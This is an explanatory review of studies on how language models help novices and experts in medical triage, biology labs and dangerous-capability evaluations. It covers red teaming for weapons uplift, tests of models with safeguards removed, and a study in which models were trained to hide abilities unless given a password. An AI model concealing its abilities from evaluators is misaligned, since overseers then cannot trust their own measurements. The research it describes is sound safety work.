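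The participants were also acting, for £2.25 each, and had nothing at stake. People who are actually ill have more reason to persist and can answer questions about how they feel. But the participants had a written account of every important symptom, whereas real patients have to notice their symptoms first and may be frightened or in pain. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

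Some evidence from real patients is more encouraging. Cotte and colleagues studied how patients' intentions and the care they sought changed after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. According to Cheng's (2026) summary of the research on the website *2 Minute Medicine*, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This does not contradict the Oxford result, because a platform designed for assessing symptoms may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

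A more serious gap for the question of expertise is that no clinicians used the same models on the same scenarios, so the trial can't separate the effect of lacking medical knowledge from the general difficulty of working with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. If that holds more widely, medical knowledge would recover only part of the loss.

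### Newer models

The models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. Better models could reduce the first loss by asking for missing details, and the second by giving a clear recommendation.

Newer models don't always give better advice about seeking care, even when tested without a user. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a comparison of ChatGPT versions in which only a few models, such as o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. The rest always recommended a medical evaluation. This caution might offset people's tendency to underestimate urgency, but advice that is the same for nearly every symptom doesn't help people decide whether to seek care.

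Other tests of newer systems have found alarming error rates, but these depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a health feature that OpenAI had launched that January. The feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The test had no human users, and the prompt made the model choose one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department, without asking questions first.

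In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the 60 basic cases from that study to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the March version of the paper, the researchers had argued that natural wording restores the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim in the October version because the result reversed when they used the original cases. The models' accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt, 78.7% when they replied in their own words to a message written like a patient's, and 84.4% when they had to answer the same message with one letter.

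The format mattered most in the four cases behind the headline figure. The models' recommendations were scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% with free replies, and 21% with patient-style messages and single-letter answers. None of the free replies recommended staying at home. They typically recommended seeing someone the same day and going to the emergency department under certain conditions, which the scorers counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. In one case of suspected diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

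A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. But a conditional plan requires a lay user to take a measurement, interpret it and act on it, and the Oxford participants had trouble just choosing between a few suggested conditions. About 60% of the free replies depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no human users, so it doesn't show how well people would answer the questions or follow the plans.

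These findings weaken confidence in any single figure for how often chatbots get urgency right, including the Oxford trial's, since that trial also required an exact match on a fixed scale. They cast less doubt on the trial's comparison between groups, because everyone answered the same two questions in the same format. The format alone is therefore unlikely to explain why chatbot users were worse at naming conditions.

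The same paper suggests that developers could supply some of the expertise that patients lack. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in the paper, when the researchers added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed care, though they ran this test only once. Kopka and Feufel (2026) also improved models' advice, especially about self-care, with prompts modelled on how people make decisions in practice. They did not test whether this helped users make better decisions.

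Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose letting models ask questions and giving them scripted answers, which would avoid the need for a simulated patient. This would test whether a model asks for the right information, but not whether a person understands the advice that follows.

A larger trial with human users and newer models finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published. The registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), lists 6,360 participants. According to a copy of the registration at Syfrah (2025), each participant read one of 48 short cases, suggested up to three causes and chose a level of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers should show how often a chatbot corrects a mistake and how often it leads someone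 to abandon a good guess, which the Oxford trial could not measure.

The researchers excluded participants who finished in under three minutes in the search group and in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. If hasty participants do worse, the stricter limit would make DeepSeek look better than it is. The team also gave the cases to 33 experienced physicians and to four models working alone. The registration lists no physicians using DeepSeek, so even this trial would not show how much more a doctor could get from the same model.

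## Novices using language models for biology

A model can outscore experts on a biology test and still be of limited use to someone who knows little biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Governments and AI companies worry about such scores because much of the knowledge that helps researchers study viruses could also help someone make a biological weapon. The danger depends partly on whether novices can get that knowledge out of a model and use it.

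Two studies from February 2026 seem to disagree about how much language models help novices with biology. Novices did far better with the models than without them on computer tasks, but little or no better in a laboratory.

### Tasks at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of difficult problems. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm. Many of the problems were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Participants had up to an hour and a half for each of these, and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Everyone could search the internet, and those in the AI group could also consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers.

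After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. This is a large improvement, by a factor of about 3.4. The paper's abstract describes it as being 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models.

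Strict marking partly explains the low scores. On three of the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the person selected every true statement from a list and no false ones. When the researchers gave partial credit, people with models also scored higher than people without them.

Novices with language models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with experiments, novices scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, while experts working without AI scored 0.222. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without models and 0.413 with them, while experts scored 0.310. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 0.325 against 0.253 for novices with models.

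The comparison with experts favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. So a novice with a model can match an expert who has much less time, which is impressive but less alarming than matching one who has the same amount of time.

The study was also small. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects like English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person's results with and without models keeps differences in ability from skewing the comparison, but ten people are too few to show how much novices vary. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the long programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single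 task, so the result for each task comes from only about 15 people.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary comparing the two February studies, calls both randomised controlled trials. In this study, that label fits only the part with the programmers. Some participants had previously tested language models or worked on prompts, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

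The benefit varied widely between tasks. It was largest on one of the programming tasks, where people with models averaged 0.778 and people without them 0.167. On the 13-hour virology exercise, the group without models scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject. They think this turned a search for information, where models would have helped, into an exercise in reading a paper. The virology exercise was the longest task, so it doesn't fit Scale AI's statement in its summary that the gaps were largest on longer, more complex tasks.

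### Scoring below the model

The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The model scores appear to be those of the best model on each test, which is a demanding standard because participants couldn't know in advance which model would be best. The novices sometimes did about as well as the average model, as on the test about human pathogens, where they scored 0.413 and the average model scored 0.411.

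The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211 and the average model 0.107. The researchers suggest that people add more when questions are open-ended. The evidence is thin because the study used only 18 of these questions, and a score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had found the full questions online, so some of the apparent human contribution may have come from web searches.

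Novices may have fallen short on the other tests partly because they didn't defer to the models enough. The researchers report that people who deferred more tended to score higher, and the hesitant novice in the worked illustration would also have scored higher by accepting everything. But an analysis of participants' notes found that 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. One participant noticed that two models contradicted each other about an answer option and did outside research to settle it.

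That kind of checking is sensible, and the association doesn't prove that less of it would have raised anyone's score, because nobody randomly assigned participants to defer or be sceptical. An easy question might make people more willing to accept the model's answer and the answer more likely to be right. The percentages are also rough. Language models did the labelling, and the figures fit a total of 77 cases. The study had only 57 participants, so the figures probably count some people more than once.

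The participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they needed to check their answers. People with models were more confident than people without them, and better calibrated in the sense that they scored higher at the same stated confidence. But when they said they were 100% confident, their scores averaged only about 0.45, compared with about 0.35 for people without models.

People may also misjudge what kind of help they are getting. Participants most often chose explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35%), and only 12% chose finding errors. But in the researchers' analysis of the notes, people with access to models corrected major mistakes much more often, while access had no clear effect on how often people explained things in their own words or did independent research.

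### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Each person had 156 hours available. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

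The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the stages separate. They taught participants safety but no laboratory techniques. Participants received goals without instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

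| Task | Completed with models | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (with a harmless virus) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (measuring the amount of RNA in a sample) | 10% | 7% |
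| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with models and five without them did so. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the work proved far harder than expected, so the trial was too small to settle much on this measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

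With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters expected. They were wrong about how many people would finish, but the trial can't firmly rule out that they were right about the relative benefit of having a model.

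Cell culture gives the best evidence that the models helped. The difference between 68.8% with models and 55.3% without narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy because the people who dropped out may have differed between groups. People with models also finished the task about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

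The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for some participants being more skilled. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that very probably contains the true value if the model's assumptions hold). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

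The pooled estimate is more useful for ruling out a very large effect than for proving a small one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices like these much less than a fivefold uplift.

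People with models also tended to get further even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. Depending on the task, the estimated probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it may seem because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also passed the first three, so a few more people starting a task can put one group ahead at every later step.

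It is hard to estimate real-world danger from these results. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate stages into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they also couldn't ask anyone for advice or study outside the sessions, which could make a real attempt easier. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

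### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

A small part of the gap between the two studies comes from their different measures. The 4.16 from the computer tasks is a ratio of odds, while the 1.4 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates. Converted to a ratio of success rates, the 4.16 becomes about 3.4. The participants also differed. Half of those in the laboratory came from biological fields, while the people answering most of the computer-based questions mainly had backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences. But these differences don't obviously account for such a wide gap.

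The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. The participants' views support this explanation, as both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

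But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. If hands-on skill were the main obstacle, one would expect models to help less with cell culture than with molecular cloning. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor at the bench, but it was the easiest of the three core tasks and the one with the strongest evidence that models helped. Models gave no visible advantage in molecular cloning, although an essential part of that task is done at a computer, where participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to use.

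In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials for cloning. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials, and only 12 then succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the bottleneck. But those 56 included people who had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

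Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 people had used in their last attempt. 33 had the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 31 made choices that ruled out success however well they handled the equipment. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% implied by the original count.

People who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able in general, and might also have been better at the practical work, so we can't conclude that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. These figures also cover only the group with models. The internet group completed cloning about as often, so wrong advice may have cancelled out the models' help without leaving people worse off than with a search engine.

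The models' mistakes mattered so much because novices were unlikely to spot them. According to the trial's records, the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. An expert might plausibly have noticed that a suggestion made no sense, or asked a question that exposed the error, but the trial included no experts and so couldn't test this.

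The benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave a misleading impression of what novices could do in a laboratory. Like the medical exam questions in the Oxford study, they supply facts that a novice would first have to notice and describe. Novices taking the benchmarks could skip most of this by giving the model the question as written. Their improvement is real, but it was measured on problems that an expert had already set out.

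### Getting help from the models

Novices might have done better in the laboratory if they had been better at using the models. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use varied widely, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a dish of cells could show a model what a beginner doesn't know how to describe. The 40% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

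Ignorance of the feature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, and this covered image tools. Perhaps people forgot, or didn't realise that what they were looking at was worth asking about. Not realising this would reflect a lack of domain expertise more than a lack of skill in using AI.

Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture, the only task for which the researchers examined this. Each standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For the number of images uploaded, the estimate was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. These intervals are too wide to rule out an effect. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide any benefit. Still, there is no sign that using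 the models more would have solved the problem.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the first group's disappointment probably came more from the models than from the difficulty of the work.

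Prior biology experience did not measurably change how much the models helped (P = 0.27), and neither did prior experience with language models (P = 0.12). The estimates suggested, if anything, a smaller benefit for people with more of either kind of experience. But the researchers could test this only on cell culture, because too few people completed the later tasks. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the test compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.

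*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is reasonable and fits the workplace studies in which users had to supply knowledge that the model lacked, but neither of the February studies measured it. GovAI has called for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts.

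General reasoning ability mattered more than either kind of experience. Each additional standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. This relationship was nearly the same in both groups, so the models don't seem to have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners the way AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people in Argentina.

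### What newer models might change

Both studies used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task. Newer models are also much more reliable when prompts are poorly written. This could matter more for novices than for experts, because novices write more of the poor prompts. They would get better answers without learning any biology or getting better at prompting.

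By a rough calculation, better advice on choosing materials might have doubled the share of people with models who finished the cloning task, from 16% to 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, as among the 29 who did choose correctly, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have finished. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly were likely to be more able. It could also be too low if newer models gave better help with the practical work.

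Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift. However, their evidence comes from old conversations, and new participants might ask different questions or misunderstand the answers in different ways.

Developers are also trying to make benchmarks more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says existing benchmarks may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of everyday work because they use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. The new test should better measure whether a model can recognise a problem from messy evidence. But it gives the agent that evidence directly, whereas many of the novices in the trial never showed the model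 a picture.

Better answers alone may not be enough for some users. Of the 29 people who had the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, 17 still failed. The trial's researchers suggest that novices may need other interfaces, such as augmented reality, which could show them what to do as they work.

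## How evaluators choose whose skill to test with

The laboratory trial measured what novices got out of mid-2025 models. A developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know the most that anyone is likely to get out of it. Novices are poor testers for this because they may miss abilities that a better-prepared user would find. Evaluators therefore work hard on elicitation, and they also bring in specialists for dangerous subjects such as biology.

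### Getting the best out of a model

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the British government's testers draw out a model's abilities. They prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts, and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They also generate several answers and keep the best one. They may also build a scaffold (software that runs the model through repeated rounds of work and revision) or have several copies of the model criticise each other's answers.

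The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. A tester who leaves them out may in effect be testing a much weaker model. The institute wrote a checklist to make its results depend less on individual researchers' talent. The steps include setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and sharing both negative and positive results. The institute still describes elicitation as part science and part craft.

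Repeated attempts are useful mainly to people who can recognise a good answer. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A tester who can recognise the right answer, or has a program that can check it, gets nearly all of that benefit. A novice who can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random is right only 20% of the time. Choosing the most common answer instead helps only if the model's right answers match each other more often than its wrong ones do.

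Prompting alone can miss abilities that further training brings out. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting succeeded on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered the ability from the most resistant models. The researchers recommend further training where possible. Because they hid these abilities on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often skilled prompting misses an ability in an ordinary model.

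### A bound or a forecast

An evaluator may want an upper bound on what any user could obtain from a model, or a forecast of what a typical user will obtain. To find the upper bound, the evaluator wants the most capable testers, good tools and many attempts, and reports the best result. A forecast requires testers who resemble the expected users and work under realistic conditions, and the evaluator reports the average result and how widely results vary.

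Anthropic used its automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. According to its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic tested several versions, including one without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Its staff studied failures, revised their prompts to address them, and reported the highest score from any version.

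The best result testers obtain is a lower bound on what a model can do. It can be treated as an upper bound only if the testers were at least as capable as the users they stood in for and had similar resources. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and can tighten the safeguards. But if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers have to anticipate everyone who will ever work on it.

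Some companies specify the kind of user in their risk thresholds. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines a lower threshold, CB-1, as significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher threshold, CB-2, is a model's ability to substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons.

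Anthropic's trial for known biological weapons used biologists with doctorates. If they fail with the model's help, people with less training are unlikely to succeed, so testing them makes sense as an upper bound. But if they succeed, it remains unclear whether someone with an undergraduate degree could do the same.

The institute also uses elicitation to study different kinds of malicious user, who vary in domain expertise, elicitation skill and the computing power they can afford. This could produce a separate bound for each kind, which would be more useful for choosing safeguards than a single bound for everyone.

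### Trials with trained scientists

In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biological plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so the study only weakly suggests that experts benefited more. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models.

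Trials of this kind remained rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial for only Anthropic, evidently leaving out OpenAI's earlier study. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards.

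Anthropic's later trials used people with more training. For the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had published. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

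The 12 biologists who used the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for the six who had only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol. A plan can earn most of the points and still be useless, so the number of critical failures is a better indicator of danger than the score.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
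| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview without a human user | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. The figures are imprecise. People with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

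The last row suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone. The protocols the model wrote alone scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with its help. The comparison is imperfect because the groups are too small to rank and Anthropic gave the unaided model extra tools, but a large contribution from the biologists would probably still have been visible.

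In another trial, ten biologists used the same model to work out a catastrophic scenario in detail. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Sometimes the model had added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, much as models repeated the mistakes of clinicians who had missed a diagnosis.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists do red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Several concluded that the model helps most in areas the user knows least about. One warned that it may seem this way partly because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. If so, experts' ratings of the model's help in unfamiliar fields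 may be less reliable.

#### Pairing scientists with skilled AI users

Anthropic's newer trials add a person skilled at using AI. In a trial for the June 2026 system card of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that similar work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

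Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. It repeated the exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though Anthropic reports that the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had written which plans. The specialists also noticed a technical trade-off that the model hadn't mentioned.

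Every team in both exercises had the model and someone skilled at using it. The results therefore don't show how large the gap would have been without them, and it may have been small to begin with.

Anthropic's November trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 produced modestly better results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's findings that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should state what score would have triggered its higher threshold.

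Other companies' published assessments rely more on expert opinion. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its own biologists tested an OpenAI model and judged that it gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes using published research, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgement to identify scenarios in which the model might help cause severe harm, and calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. Expert opinions are cheaper to collect than trial results, but they don't show how much better people do with the model.

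### The argument for testing with experts

The argument has four premises:

1. What people get from a model depends on their domain expertise and their skill at elicitation.
2. Some eventual users will have these skills, or will have help from people who do.
3. Evaluators have to assess a model before they can observe those users.
4. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it.

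If all four are true, evaluators should use testers at least as skilled as the most capable users they are worried about.

Some direct evidence that users' skill matters comes from Anthropic, which reported that in chemistry Claude Mythos 5 provided more capability to users with more expertise and better elicitation. Anthropic based this overall judgement on red teaming and a small trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

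The premise about underestimating danger is a judgement about which error does more harm. It is easy to accept for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but overestimating danger does harm too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that block some advanced biology research requests and pass them to an older model. Vetted researchers can apply for wider access, but others may lose help with legitimate work. For less serious risks, that loss might outweigh the benefit of extra caution.

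#### Expert results may overstate what novices can do

Novices may not be able to reproduce what an expert achieves with a model. When science fellows at Anthropic tried to design a dangerous agent with Claude Mythos 5.1, they found they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

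This is a strong objection to using expert results to forecast what novices will do, but not to using them as an upper bound. If experts fail with good tools and enough time, that is evidence that novices would fail too, provided the experts used the model well.

#### Experts may use AI badly

Three chemistry experts rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0, meaning it gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They may have differed in their skill with AI, the scenarios they explored or how strictly they judged the answers. With so few raters, one disappointing session can greatly change the overall result.

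A specialist with little skill at using AI may set too low a bound on what a model can do. People with both skills are presumably rare, so it makes sense to pair specialists with skilled AI users. Evaluators can also check the result by running the model alone on the same task. Claude Mythos Preview did as well alone as the biologists who used it.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, agrees that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold but calls for more experts and independent checks. The reviewers also suspect that elicitation was weak in an automated test with no human user. They estimate that the human comparison group had two to ten times the resources of the model, which Anthropic limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Good elicitation takes computing power as well as skill,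 so even an expertly run test could understate a model's abilities if it uses too little computing power.

#### Experts' methods can reach novices later

After a model is released, an expert can turn a successful method into a prompt, a scaffold or a finished program that novices can use. A trial with novices at the time of release may therefore underestimate what novices can do with the model six months later. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week laboratory trial, notes that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

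Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could fix some of the weaknesses that testers found, by reducing invented citations and helping Claude Mythos 5 keep track of requirements over long sessions. The AI Security Institute hopes to use elicitation for forecasting, because what models can do only with special effort today may indicate what later models will do more easily.

Judgement is harder to pass on than a strategy or a list of common mistakes, which can be written into a prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for example, raised a model's accuracy by telling it to reason like a frontline clinician. But a prompt can't ensure that a novice will recognise a failed experiment and report it to the model. Expert results are therefore a better guide to what novices will eventually do on tasks where software can check the work than on tasks where someone has to notice what went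 wrong.

#### Agents may need little human skill

The user's skill matters less when an agent can complete the whole task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had no active defenders.

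For tasks like this, testing the AI alone can give a better bound than a trial with human users, and it is much easier to repeat. But someone still has to choose the tools, budget and instructions, so skill at using AI affects the test even when nobody intervenes during it. In biology, an agent may soon make the user's expertise unimportant for writing a protocol, but someone still has to carry the protocol out.

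### How often to run trials

A thorough trial takes longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti puts this gap at days or a few weeks. Preparing the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the benchmarks that novices took in the computer study. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but it is much less useful for ruling out risks once models outperform experts on it. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is finding people who can organise them, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. A reliable comparison between models would still need enough participants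 using each one.

He proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of every model. The trials would show whether the quick tests accurately indicate what people can do. At the same price per trial, two a year would cost about $3.8 million. He suggests that companies could pool the money or that government institutes could run the trials.

This plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected, but it can't recall published weights. Waiting for the next trial could also be too risky if the possible harm is very large. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building and testing them takes time.

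Anthropic's 16-hour trials fit release schedules more easily, but they test only written plans. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because it thinks they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Skipping them to save effort is reasonable if the cheaper tests can be trusted, which Righetti's regular trials would check.

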